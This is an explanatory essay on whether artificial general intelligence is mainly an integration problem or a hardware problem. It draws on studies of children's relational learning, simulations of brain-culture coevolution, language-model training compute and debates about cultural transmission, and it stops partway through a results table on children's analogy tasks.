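# Is artificial general intelligence an integration problem or a hardware problem? The argument from culturally transmitted knowledge

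## The question and the argument, step by step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about what still separates today's systems from it. Some expect more computing power to close the gap, some think a learning method is missing, and some think most of the parts already exist but engineers have yet to make them work together. One argument for the last view starts from the claim that humans, whose brains are much like ape brains, outperform apes mainly because they acquire knowledge through culture. If that is right, a machine that has absorbed the same knowledge may not need special hardware or vastly more computing power.

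The knowledge in question is relational, meaning that it concerns how things relate to one another (cause, proportion, kinship, "more than") rather than what single things look like. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2003), in *Why We're So Smart*, cites a study by Keil and Batterman in which four-year-olds took an uncle to be a nice man with a pipe. Children learn only later that an uncle is a brother of one's mother or father. Mollica and Piantadosi (2021), in *Logical word learning*, describe a similar test of the word "grandpa", in which Keil gave children stories about a nice old man who was no relation and about a parent's evil father. Children with a mean age of five years and seven months tended to accept the nice old man as a grandpa. Those with a mean age of nine years and nine months were more willing to accept the evil father, though some still made mistakes.

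A child who has learned the relation "uncle" can make inferences that she could not make just from looking at typical uncles. She can work out that a baby may be somebody's uncle, that her uncle's daughter is her cousin, and that the brother of the hero's mother in a story is the hero's uncle. She could hardly have learned the concept by sight, and languages differ in which family relations they have words for, as Mollica and Piantadosi point out. Association alone would not have taught it to her either. Gentner (2016), in *Language as Cognitive Tool Kit*, observes that "cow" is strongly associated with both "calf" and "milk", and that a learner who records only the strength of the association cannot tell that mare and colt are related as cow and calf are. A relational word also directs attention. Calling a cat a pet, a carnivore or a good mouser picks out a different set of its relations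 each time.

### What "hardware" and "integration" can mean

Calling AGI a hardware problem may mean that developers need more chips of today's kind, and so more compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It may instead mean that developers need chips that work on a different principle. *AGI Systems*, a textbook chapter, lists neuromorphic (brain-like) computing among the possible ways past the limits of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In discussions of humans and apes, "hardware" usually means the brain's neurons, working memory and processing power, for which "brain capacity" is a clearer name.

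Evidence for one of these claims need not bear on the others. If biologists showed that the human brain has no special circuit that an ape brain lacks, that would weaken the case for a chip that copies such a circuit. A machine might still need a lot of compute, because the human brain, even if its design is ordinary for a primate, is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and may need to be that large. The forum comment *You aren't really engaging with the evidence* attributes the unique abilities of humans to culture, in the form of mental programs that people acquire through language, and adds that the evolution of those programs required vast synaptic capacity. So a person can fully accept the cultural explanation and still expect AGI to depend on computing power.

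"Integration" is ambiguous too. In one sense, it means joining modules that different teams built separately. In an early example from the forum post *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, the ChatGPT of the time failed at adding large numbers and broke the rules of chess. A plugin that passed mathematical questions to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha helped with the arithmetic without more training, and a chess engine would do the same for chess. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) extends this to a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) with complementary skills, which together might produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. The paper suggests that the spread of shared communication protocols may matter as much as the skill of individual agents, and that the network will stay sparse if agents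 remain costly to deploy.

In the other sense, engineers start from one trained model and build a software scaffold around it. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory, a procedure for working in steps and sometimes other agents to work with. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) defends this version. It agrees that language models alone fall short of AGI, but argues that the main bottleneck is the lack of a coordination layer rather than a lack of patterns in the model. This layer would tie the patterns to the constraints of a task, verify their use, track the state of the work and decide when to assert, revise or refuse an answer. *Position* (2026) falls between the two senses. It proposes a system that splits a task into parts and sends each part to an agent suited to it.

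The argument from culture fits the scaffold better than the patchwork. Its central idea is that a single learner can take in much of what a culture knows, as a person does, whereas a calculator or a chess engine takes in none of it. The fit also depends on how AGI is defined. *Position* requires optimal performance across a nearly infinite range of human tasks, which makes a division of labour hard to avoid. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses a "minimal AGI" that only has to match the competence and coordination ability of an average person working alone, and one well-equipped model might meet that standard.

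### How a language model is trained and run

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, that developers train to predict text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the procedure. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software for GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network starts with random parameters, so its early predictions are no better than chance. Given "The cat is on the", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token in the source text, then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network would give that token a higher probability.

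Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. For a single token, −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Billions of small corrections, over books, articles, websites and code, bring the average down.

Millière and Buckner give a theoretical reason why this should teach a network about uncles. The series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 is more efficient to encode as the first seven primes than to memorise item by item. Similarly, a network that has to complete sentences about thousands of different families will do better if its parameters somehow encode that an uncle is a parent's brother. This makes it plausible that networks acquire relations in this way, but only tests can show whether a given network has done so.

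Developers then train the network further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to produce answers that this second network scores highly. Since Millière and Buckner wrote, developers have added much more training on problems with checkable answers, which has produced "reasoning" models that work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

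Running the model is simpler. It receives a prompt, predicts a token, adds that token to the text and predicts the next one. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, but it can still pick up a task from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a few English sentences with their French translations are enough to show that the next sentence needs translating. This learning lasts only while the examples remain in the text the model is processing.

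A rule of thumb gives the compute for both stages. If a network uses all of its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token. In training, correcting the parameters takes roughly another 4*N* operations per token, so training on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating one token with it takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the training run used about as much compute as generating six trillion tokens.

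### The premises

The cultural-knowledge argument seems to have no single author. Its parts come from developmental psychology, anthropology and AI research, and they fit together like this:

1. Human and ape brains differ mainly in degree.
2. The gap between what humans and apes can do comes from relational knowledge.
3. Culture transmits that knowledge, through language, teaching, imitation and artefacts.
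4. Machines can now absorb it.
5. So what remains on the way to AGI is integration.

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) comes closest to a scholarly statement of premises 2 to 4. It describes a language as a store of "culturally evolved abstractions". On this view, a sufficiently powerful learning system, biological or artificial, that takes in language will recover many of the conceptual and causal structures behind human thought. But if only enormous networks are "sufficiently powerful", the same claim supports the case for compute.

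Assessing Premise 1 requires comparing brains and giving apes and small children the same tasks. Gentner lists three candidate explanations of human superiority: better innate knowledge, greater processing capacity or stronger learning mechanisms, and participation in language and culture. She argues for the last two together, so one of the argument's main sources does not credit culture alone. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, goes much further and claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence, apart from an inborn human drive to imitate. Yet it also says that larger artificial networks learn more from the same data, and that larger brains probably do too. The premise is therefore ambiguous, because a difference in degree can be very large. The argument works only if the difference is too small to explain the gap in performance, which is a stronger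 claim than that humans have no special brain circuit.

The most useful evidence on the claim about relational knowledge comes from changing what a learner knows without changing the brain. If children or apes fail a relational task but succeed once they have symbols for the relation, a lack of knowledge was limiting them. If they still fail after ample training, brain capacity is the more likely explanation. Gentner's thesis that analogy and relational language strengthen each other predicts some of both results.

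Supporting premise 3 requires cases in which transmission fails or takes a different course, such as deaf children who grow up without a shared language, speakers of languages with few number words, and populations that lose contact with their neighbours. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known argument from such comparisons. Foresight Institute's *The Software of Civilization* states the premise in a very strong form, describing minds as "cultural software" that runs on brains, and cites feral children who never learn a language. These children are poor evidence because they have usually also gone without care, company and adequate food, and some may have had disabilities from the start.

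The word "now" in premise 4 marks a real change. Mollica and Piantadosi describe an early network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family trees. It was given a person and a relation, such as "father", and had to name the relative. The network formed a usable internal code for features such as gender, but it generalised poorly. The test for a present-day model is whether it can apply a relation to families, words and problems absent from its training text.

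Even a model that passes might have only the products of culture. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) distinguishes having those products from taking part in their transmission, which means inheriting, reinterpreting and extending knowledge. It treats participation as a requirement of general intelligence, but concedes that this is harder to establish than the need for the products. Millière and Buckner raise the same issue through the psychologist Michael Tomasello's "ratchet", in which each generation starts where the last one stopped. To contribute to the ratchet, a learner has to recognise what is new in a solution and explain it to others. In January 2024 they thought this might be beyond the architectures of the time. They were judging the models of that period, and by November 2026, according to *Organizing Intelligence*, developers were running thousands of agents in parallel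 on open mathematical problems.

Premise 5 does not follow from the other four. *Limits to Learning* accepts most of this account of humans but concludes that data sets the limit on intelligence, since even a brilliant learner must either copy what others have found or gather new observations by trial and error. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy also attributes human success mainly to cumulative culture, the knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could work out. He concludes that people have less to fear from an explosion of machine intelligence than many believe. To conclude from the role of culture that artificial general intelligence is an integration problem, one has to assume that human learners bring nothing else to the task that machines still lack.

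### The rival answers

People who put computing power first can accept that existing methods work and expect larger training runs to supply what is missing. They see many scaffolds as temporary repairs and think a better-trained model will eventually add large numbers without a plugin. *Position* attacks this view as a dogma. In principle, an experiment can separate the two views. Researchers would improve the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, then substitute a model trained with more compute while keeping the scaffold fixed, and compare the gains. The results are harder to interpret when developers change both at once, as they often do.

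A third possibility is that neither will be enough, because an algorithm is missing. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from around GPT-5's launch in 2025, names memory, continuous learning and possibly judgement and insight as candidates. Its author admits to not knowing what is missing and notes that ChatGPT already has a form of memory. In *AGI Is Not Coming*, the blogger Torrielli is more definite. He calls "bolting on" memory or agency to a trained transformer a category error, because he thinks transformers lack them as a result of the architecture itself. Coordination among agents may pose a similar difficulty. *Organizing Intelligence* relays a warning from OpenAI researchers that agents trained together easily settle into working independently and never learn to divide the labour. Better software around the agents might fix this, or they might need a new training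 method.

To return to kinship, suppose someone invents a word for "the younger brother of one's mother" and explains it to a child and to a language model. Both can use it correctly for the rest of the conversation. A month later, the child may still remember the word and may have connected it with inheritance, birthdays and family quarrels. The model's parameters have not changed, so it will not know the word in a new conversation unless a scaffold has saved a note and adds it to the prompt. Someone who favours integration will say that good notes and retrieval are a form of memory and may be enough. Someone who thinks an algorithm is missing will reply that adding notes does not reorganise what the model already knows, and that many skills cannot be written down as notes. A fair test would be to give a person and a model with notes the same unfamiliar work for several months and see whether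 the model's improvement levels off while the person's continues.

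## Formal models of learning from others, and whether they carry over to machines

Researchers who study evolution build mathematical models to find out when an animal does better by copying others than by working things out alone. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich, 2018) models brain size directly, simulating a population whose brains, knowledge and ways of learning evolve together. The hypothesis is that natural selection favoured larger brains because they can store and manage more useful information, which an animal may acquire through its own trial and thought (individual learning) or from others (social learning).

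### One life in the simulation

The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual has a brain of size 1 and inherits traits that determine how likely it is to learn from others, how likely to look beyond its parent for a teacher, and how well it can tell who knows most. At the start, everyone learns alone. A single number represents everything useful an individual knows, such as where to find food or how to make a tool, and this number cannot exceed the individual's brain size.

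Each generation starts with births. Groups whose members know more can grow larger, and within a group, individuals who know more may have more offspring. The strength of this advantage within the group is called "reproductive skew". Children inherit their parent's brain size and tendencies, with occasional mutations. They then learn, either from the parent or alone, and get a second round to improve on the result. In this round, individual learners try again alone, while social learners can copy an unrelated adult. A social learner that only copies its parent gains nothing from the second round, which is a deliberate handicap in the model. About one individual in ten then moves to another group.

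Finally, each individual survives or dies. An individual with no knowledge and a brain of size *b* dies with probability *b*²/10,000, which is 25% for size 50 and 100% for size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, and a given amount lowers it more in a rich environment. The survivors become the next parents. Each run lasts 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

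An individual learner acquires, on average, knowledge equal to a fixed fraction of its brain size, while a social learner acquires a fixed fraction of what its teacher knows. If individual learning fills half the brain, an animal needs a brain of size 80 to learn 40 units of knowledge alone, and an empty brain of that size carries a 64% risk of death. A perfect copier whose teacher knows 40 units can hold them in a brain of size 40, which carries a 16% risk when empty. Social learners can therefore manage with smaller brains at first, and in the simulation brains shrink while social learners are replacing individual learners. Brains start to grow again once most of the population learns socially.

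The model therefore doesn't support the idea that humans got culture instead of better brains. In simulated species that mainly learn socially, brain size and knowledge correlate at 0.99, compared with 0.78 in species that mainly learn alone. This partly follows from the model's assumption that knowledge cannot exceed brain size, so the model can't show whether a small brain with a rich culture would have done just as well. It does show how a growing stock of knowledge could have made the benefits of larger brains outweigh their drawbacks, so the importance of culture is no reason to expect that a small network will be enough.

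### When knowledge starts to accumulate

Muthukrishna and colleagues count a species' culture as cumulative when an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge on its own. Few combinations of settings in their model produce cumulative culture.

The most important condition is faithful copying. Suppose a teacher knows 100 units and learners pick up 85 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5. About 4% of the learners will know more than the teacher, through luck or a useful mistake. If they pick up 95 on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5, about 30% will. The next generation can choose its teachers from these learners, so the gains add up as long as the new brains can hold more than 100 units. In the simulation, when everyone starts as a social learner, copying above 85% fidelity is enough for social learning and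 large brains to evolve under many settings. When everyone starts as an individual learner, which is more realistic, fidelity has to be close to 100%.

Copying is also useless where nobody knows anything, so effective individual learning has to come first. But if individuals learn too well alone, they have little reason to copy. The environment has to be rich enough for knowledge to bring in the resources that sustain the brain holding it. Reproductive skew also has to be low. When the most knowledgeable individuals have nearly all the offspring, selection quickly favours large-brained individual learners. The population then loses the variation from which social learning could spread, and it often goes extinct. Cumulative culture is most likely when skew is just above zero, a level Muthukrishna and colleagues associate with mostly monogamous societies and with those that raise children cooperatively.

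Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, reached a similar result with a separate simulation. They found that brain size and culture can each drive growth in the other in a social species that occasionally invents useful but mentally demanding behaviours. The process is more likely to start when some of these behaviours benefit the individual and others benefit the group. The agreement between the two simulations shows that the mechanism is coherent, but it doesn't show that the process actually happened.

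The 2018 model also doesn't explain how a species comes to copy well. The modellers chose the fidelity of copying and worked out what follows when it is high. That single number stands for imitation, teaching, tolerance of others and an understanding of what they are trying to do. Anyone who thinks that AI still lacks a learning method could say that the missing method is part of what the number represents.

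The simulation also leaves out how fast the environment changes. In other models, the speed of change determines whether genes, individual learning or cultural learning does best. Henrich summarised the results on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. If the environment changes slowly, evolution can encode the answer in genes. At moderate speed, learning from the previous generation works best. If change is fast, the previous generation's knowledge is out of date, and individuals have to learn for themselves. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training faces a comparable problem. Its knowledge of arithmetic will not go out of date, but its knowledge of a company's internal procedures might do so within weeks.

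### A possible leap, and what copying costs

A 2019 argument applies the 2018 simulation to AI. Evolution first produced good individual learners. Social learning then became advantageous, and a feedback loop carried one species far ahead of its relatives. AI might follow the same course. Once machines learn well enough by themselves, methods that let them reuse one another's results, by imitation or by transferring parts of trained models, could cause a sudden rise in ability.

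The work those methods would take depends on what social learning is. If it is a separate human instinct, developers may have to invent a machine equivalent. If people develop it from attention, working memory and temperament, a machine with comparable general abilities might acquire it without a new component. Only the second possibility favours the integration view.

One objection is that the simulation favors copying because large brains require disproportionately more resources and their owners die. Machines don't age, and the resources a network needs may grow only in proportion to its size. Suppose a group needs to discover 100 units of knowledge, and each discovery takes one unit of brain. One brain of size 100 could make all the discoveries. Alternatively, 100 brains of size 3 could each use one unit to make a discovery and two to learn from the others.

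| How the cost of a brain grows | One brain of size 100 | 100 brains of size 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to its size | 100 | 300 |
| As its size to the power 1.5 | 1,000 | 520 |
| As the square of its size | 10,000 | 900 |

Under quadratic cost, which the simulation uses, the group costs about one eleventh as much. Under linear cost, it costs three times as much, because the capacity for social learning adds expense without saving any. Social learning saves money only if cost rises sufficiently faster than size. With these numbers, the exponent must exceed about 1.31.

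The example assumes that a brain of size 3 can take in whatever the other 99 members discover, but in the simulation a brain can't hold more knowledge than its own size. If all 100 members had to hold all 100 units, each would need a brain of size 100, and under quadratic cost the group's total would be 1,000,000. The small brains make sense if each member remains a specialist and consults the others when necessary. In that case the example compares one large learner with a group that divides the labour, which is closer to the choice between a single large model and a network of agents.

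Linear cost is also a doubtful description of real machines. The compute needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its size, but the compute needed to train it also grows with the amount of text, and developers usually give larger models more text. Doubling both model size and text would quadruple the training compute, to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest Llama 2. Training compute can therefore rise as steeply as the cost of brains in the simulation.

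On the other hand, a developer who has paid to train a model once can copy it for almost nothing, which no animal can do with its brain. The example also leaves out the memory and the connections between chips that a large model needs, as well as the price of laboratory experiments, which doesn't depend on the size of the network that planned them. It ignores time too, since a hundred learners can run a hundred experiments at once. Whether one large learner or many small ones would be cheaper therefore depends on the task and can't be determined from this example.

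Machines still have a reason to learn from people, because social learning gives them access to everything humans have already found out. The objection based on cost applies later, when a system has to discover things that nobody can show it. AGI in the sense of matching a well-educated adult mainly needs existing human knowledge, though going far beyond human ability would also require new discoveries.

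Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives another reason to doubt the leap. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's capabilities, like the one in which humans surpassed the other apes. Pope attributes the human jump to a peculiarity of evolution. Each generation of animals learned a great deal but lost it all at death and passed on only slight genetic changes, until culture let humans pass on what they had learned as well.

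A version of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, estimates the gain. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture, that is still about 120,000 updates in the time evolution takes to make one. The ratio depends entirely on what counts as an update and on the guess of one in 10,000, so it is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. But the qualitative point is sound. AI developers already keep the results of training and pass on data, code and trained parameters, so machines have no equivalent bottleneck to remove.

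It is less clear that the bottleneck explains the human case. Our ancestors may have been able to pass on knowledge for a long time but used that ability only as far as it was useful. Something else, such as a richer stock of knowledge, could then have made learning from others more valuable. On that account, a jump comes when this value crosses a threshold, and machines that learn from one another might not have reached such a threshold yet.

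### Limits that shaped human intelligence

The human route to intelligence may be a poor guide for machines because humans took it under constraints that machines lack. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, derives several features of the human mind from limits on time, computation and communication.

A human life provides less than a million hours of experience, so people have to learn from few examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text. A speaker would need more than 5,000 years to say that much at 150 words a minute. A person also has only one brain and can't add processors when a problem gets harder, so people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves and work through intermediate goals, using methods that fit into a short booklet. A computer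 with an enormous table of shortest solutions can solve any cube in at most 20 moves without intermediate goals. Finally, people can't copy the contents of one brain into another, and Griffiths treats language, teaching and cumulative culture as ways of making up for that.

He also shows how a group can carry out a calculation that none of its members performs. Suppose that half of 100 people believe one explanation of the weather and half another, and that a new observation is twice as likely under the first. If the next generation chooses its teachers in proportion to how well their beliefs predicted the observation, about 67 people will hold the first explanation. After a second observation of the same kind, 80 will. These proportions match the probabilities that Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives for someone who starts undecided. Computer scientists call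 the same procedure a particle filter. A machine with enough memory can do the calculation by itself, or its designers can spread it over many small agents.

This analysis poses a problem for the integration side of the AGI dispute. A scaffold has a language model break up tasks, plan in steps and divide work among specialists. Griffiths explains the same habits in people as ways to save computation when the mind has little of it, so a developer with enough compute might do without them. Griffiths also notes that AI developers have often found it easier and more successful to get more data than to engineer good built-in assumptions.

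Still, developers have limited compute, and they can list every answer for a puzzle with fixed rules but not for running a hospital. Machines also face some human limits in practice. Agents that can exchange only text messages are in much the same position as people, who can't read each other's minds. Griffiths expects machines to resemble humans most when they have to work independently, in real time and on many kinds of task, as a distant space probe would.

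The analysis does not fully explain why humans differ from apes. All vertebrates share these limits, as Griffiths says, yet cumulative culture is rare. The limits can explain why cumulative culture is useful, but not why one lineage developed it so far.

### Abilities younger than the brain

Another inference from human evolution is a direct argument for integration. It dates from 2006, when AI researchers still programmed many abilities separately, and begins with what its proponent called the profusion problem. Even a program that only answers questions about football fixtures would need a surprising amount of knowledge, since a user might ask for the first game after Thanksgiving, the next full moon or his daughter's birthday. A program may also need many methods. To hold a spoken conversation, it has to recognise sounds, analyse grammar, draw on facts and guess what the speaker wants.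 Engineers used a different kind of algorithm for each of these jobs, although each job depends on the others. Connecting the algorithms as separate modules that pass messages was not enough, because one module's result couldn't influence another's calculation while that calculation was still running.

Humans seem to have avoided this difficulty. People think competently about aeroplanes, parliaments and share markets, which are too recent for the brain to have evolved special mechanisms for them. So people must be reusing older mechanisms, which presumably evolved for dealing with objects and other people. This is the argument for the cognitive substrate hypothesis, which holds that a fairly small set of mechanisms underlies all human thought. A first guess is that these mechanisms handle reasoning about time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causes, uncertainty, beliefs and desires.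 If engineers can build them and make them work closely together, the rest of human-level intelligence should be comparatively easy.

Language offers some support. English uses the same pattern for motion ("went to the room"), time ("the class went on to nine o'clock") and possession ("the money went to John"). In a more direct test, researchers used Polyscheme, a software framework for combining different algorithms, to build a program that analyses the grammar of sentences using only the mechanisms in a model of how infants reason about objects. This shows that one set of mechanisms can serve two very different domains, which is still far from showing that it can serve all of them.

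The evolutionary step has a gap too. Parliaments are younger than the brain, so the mechanisms for thinking about them must either be old or be built from old material through learning. But this doesn't show that the mechanisms are few, since a brain might contain hundreds of ancient ones and use a different mixture for each new subject.

Language models have since shown, in an unexpected way, that the hope for a common basis was reasonable. A single network trained to predict text now handles grammar, facts and a speaker's likely intentions, without engineers having to join separate algorithms. Most of the integration happened inside the network during training, which developers improve with more data and compute. The profusion problem, in its original form, no longer makes AGI an integration problem, although a trained model may still need external memory, tools and supervision.

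### What perfect copying might lose

Machines can pass on knowledge far more faithfully than people can, and in the 2018 simulation fidelity is the main condition for cumulative culture. In their 2025 conversation, Patel suggested to Henrich that future AIs might form a collective brain, Henrich's term for the problem-solving power of a connected population, far larger than humanity's. They could copy everything they know, communicate directly rather than in words, and run in populations of billions. Henrich saw great potential in this but said he had no strong opinions, and he raised several worries.

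One was about mistakes, since many innovations began when somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result. This is consistent with the simulation, where fidelity describes only how much knowledge learners pick up on average. Individual results still vary around that average, and the improvements come from this variation. Copying an AI model's parameters exactly produces no variation, so developers would have to add it, for instance by training models on different data or setting them different tasks. Henrich accepted that having many variants might solve the related problem of copying a successful organisation so exactly that the copy no longer fits when circumstances change.

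Henrich also mentioned chance meetings, noting that Silicon Valley companies are more likely to cite each other's patents when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Patel replied that AIs could in effect meet everybody at once. That would solve the problem of access, but people who all hear the same things may come to think alike. Henrich worried about this kind of uniformity. Wars, pandemics and economic crises keep bringing new information into human societies, and he thought a very homogeneous system might miss such shocks.

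His own interest was in AI that helps groups of people solve problems, because people have things they care about and want to invent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) takes a similar view, classing large models as cultural and social technologies rather than autonomous agents. If a model is mainly a new way to transmit knowledge, it can enlarge the human collective brain without being a complete learner itself. It could also narrow that brain by making people's work more alike, if they let the same few models produce it.

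### Whether data sets the limit

Henrich also asked how developers would cope when training data runs out. *Limits to Learning* bases its claim that data limits intelligence partly on the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size and training data. The essay treats size as a measure of how much a system thinks and data as a measure of how much it has observed. More thinking about the same observations brings diminishing returns. Physicists could once find new laws with backyard experiments, but now they need machines that cost billions.

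The essay discusses one exception, AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and overtook centuries of human experience within days. Self-play gave it practically unlimited data, which the essay considers impossible in the world at large. But the exception also covers other fields where a computer can check answers, including much of mathematics and programming. There, a model can use compute to produce its own data by generating attempts, keeping the ones that work and learning from them. Compute produces far less data in medicine, because a trial of a new drug still has to wait for results in patients. The essay's example of the moon landings also counts against a sharp distinction between games and reality, since the astronauts did much of their training in simulators.

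In a discussion below the essay, its author estimates that a chimpanzee's brain has about a third of the roughly 100 trillion synapses in a human one, while ChatGPT had between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. The author infers that a chimpanzee should in principle have the capacity to read and write, and lacks only a training method. This treats a synapse and a parameter as equivalent, which nobody has shown. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 simulation, where accumulating knowledge made larger brains necessary. A commenter objects that intelligence includes how fast someone learns, so two learners with the same data can reach very different levels of ability. The author grants that a higher IQ extracts more from the same data, but expects more data to outweigh that advantage fairly soon.

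To make the same point, the essay asks whether the reader would rather have all the research papers of the next fifty years now or an IQ of 200. Most people would probably take the papers, but this choice doesn't separate the value of data from the value of computation, because papers contain both observations and the conclusions that thousands of people reached by thinking about them. The text on which developers train language models also contains both, which is one reason a network can learn so much from it without repeating the experiments.

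## Experiments with children and apes on relational reasoning

The simulations of cultural evolution represent everything an individual knows as one number, but experiments can test the effect of a single piece of knowledge. A researcher gives a child or a chimpanzee a word or symbol for a relation, then checks whether the learner can solve a problem it failed before.

Much of this research tests a thesis Gentner proposed in 2003. She argues that humans are exceptionally good at learning by analogy and also have symbol systems such as language and mathematics. Analogy lets people work out what relational words mean, and those words make further analogies easier to find. She considers the human advantage in analogy one of degree, but so large that it amounts to a difference in kind. In *Mutual bootstrapping between language and analogical processing*, Gentner describes the ability to line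 up relations as arguably the key inherent difference between humans and other great apes.

### How comparison reveals a relation

In Gentner's structure-mapping theory of analogy, a person compares two situations by lining up their parts under two constraints. Each thing in one situation can correspond to only one thing in the other, and if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too. For example, matching the chases in "the dog chased the cat" and "the shark chased the mackerel" pairs the dog with the shark and the cat with the mackerel, although a dog looks nothing like a shark. "The coyote chased the lynx" is easier to match with the dog sentence because the corresponding animals are also alike. "The cat chased the mouse" is harder because its cat resembles the cat in the dog sentence but corresponds to the dog. Gentner calls this a cross-mapping. Young children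 often make mistakes on such problems, and even adults sometimes pair the items that look alike, especially when they have a lot to keep in mind.

When several alignments are possible, people tend to prefer the one that preserves the largest connected system of relations. They can then use what they know about one side to fill in what is missing from the other. Suppose a child knows that lungs take oxygen out of air so people can breathe. Someone tells her that fish breathe water with their gills, a word she has never heard. If she lines up gills with lungs and water with air, she can infer that gills take oxygen out of water, without knowing what a gill looks like.

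A learner doesn't need to know the point of a comparison in advance, because comparison builds up from small local matches. Gentner and her colleagues have written this process as a computer program, and they used a related program to simulate an experiment on infants of about seven months. The infants heard 16 three-syllable strings, three times each, with a pattern such as that of "pa-ti-pa". They then reacted more often to new strings that broke the pattern than to ones that kept it. The program learned the pattern from the same 48 presentations, while some neural-network simulations of the time needed thousands of trials. Infants of that age have hardly any language, so some ability to find relations must come before words.

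According to Gentner, children take years to master relations because they rarely see two comparable cases side by side outside experiments. Young children also represent the same kind of event differently on different occasions, so they often miss the similarity.

### What relational words add

A shared word can make up for this. If adults call both a fence and a language difficulty a "barrier", a child has a reason to compare them even if she meets them months apart. Words also help people recall a relevant case. Gentner describes an experiment by Clement, Mawby and Giles in which adults read passages and later read new ones with the same underlying structure. The new passages were more likely to remind them of the old ones when the key verbs were synonyms, such as "ate" and "consumed", than when they only overlapped in meaning, such as "munched on" and "gobbled up". The adults already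 knew all the relations, so the wording affected only their recall.

Mary Jo Rattermann and Gentner tested children with a cross-mapped hiding game. The experimenter and the child each had three objects arranged by size. The experimenter hid a sticker under one of her objects, and the child could find another under the object of the same relative size in his own set. The sets were staggered, so that an object in one had a look-alike in the wrong position in the other. With richly detailed objects, three- and four-year-olds chose correctly 32% of the time, no better than chance, even though the experimenter showed them the answer after each of 14 trials.

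Another group of three-year-olds, who first heard the experimenter call the objects "daddy", "mommy" and "baby", scored 79%. With plainer objects, the same words raised three-year-olds' scores from 54% to 89%. "Big", "little" and "tiny" also helped, but neutral names such as "Freddy", "Max" and "Bobby" didn't, so the gain came from the idea of ordering by size and not just from hearing labels. Four to six weeks later, the children who had heard the family words still did better than those who hadn't. Preschoolers already use these words for things of different sizes, so the experimenter probably helped them apply an order they already knew.

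Jeff Loewenstein and Gentner ran a similar test with two identical boxes. A child watched the experimenter put a card on top of one box, on its middle shelf or underneath it, and then looked for the matching card in the other box. At three and a half, children did much better if the experimenter said "I'm putting this on the box" than if she said "I'm putting it here". By four, they no longer needed the location words. When the researchers added misleading look-alikes, four-year-olds failed with or without these words, but children of about four and a half to five did better with them. The words "top", "middle" and "bottom", which form one ordered system, helped even three-year-olds match positions between the boxes.

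*Relational language* can keep helping children for some years. In *Relational language helps children reason analogically*, children of three and a half, five and seven were better at matching two pictures by their relations when they heard such language. They then did as well with a tempting look-alike present as without one. The benefit may depend on already having some language, since Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2022) did not find it in babies in *No evidence for language benefits in infants' relational learning*.

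### Matching pairs by their relation

The psychologist David Premack devised the most widely used test of relational ability, the relational match-to-sample task, in 1983. The experimenter shows a card with two squares and asks which of two other cards goes with it. One has two circles, and the other has a circle and a triangle. The card with two circles is correct because its shapes match each other, like the squares. If the first card shows two different shapes, the card with the circle and the triangle is correct. Since neither choice repeats a shape from the first card, a learner has to compare the relations between the shapes on each card.

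*Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task* (Christie and Gentner, 2014) gave young children a version of this task in which the sample was always a "same" pair. Groups of 13 to 18 children completed eight trials each, and guessing would give 50% correct.

| Age | No help | Four practice trials with feedback | Training on "same" and "different" | A new word for the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
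| 2 | 55% | 50% | 53% | 65% |
| 3 | 56% | 56% | 69% | 71% |
| 4 | 65% | – | – | 79% |

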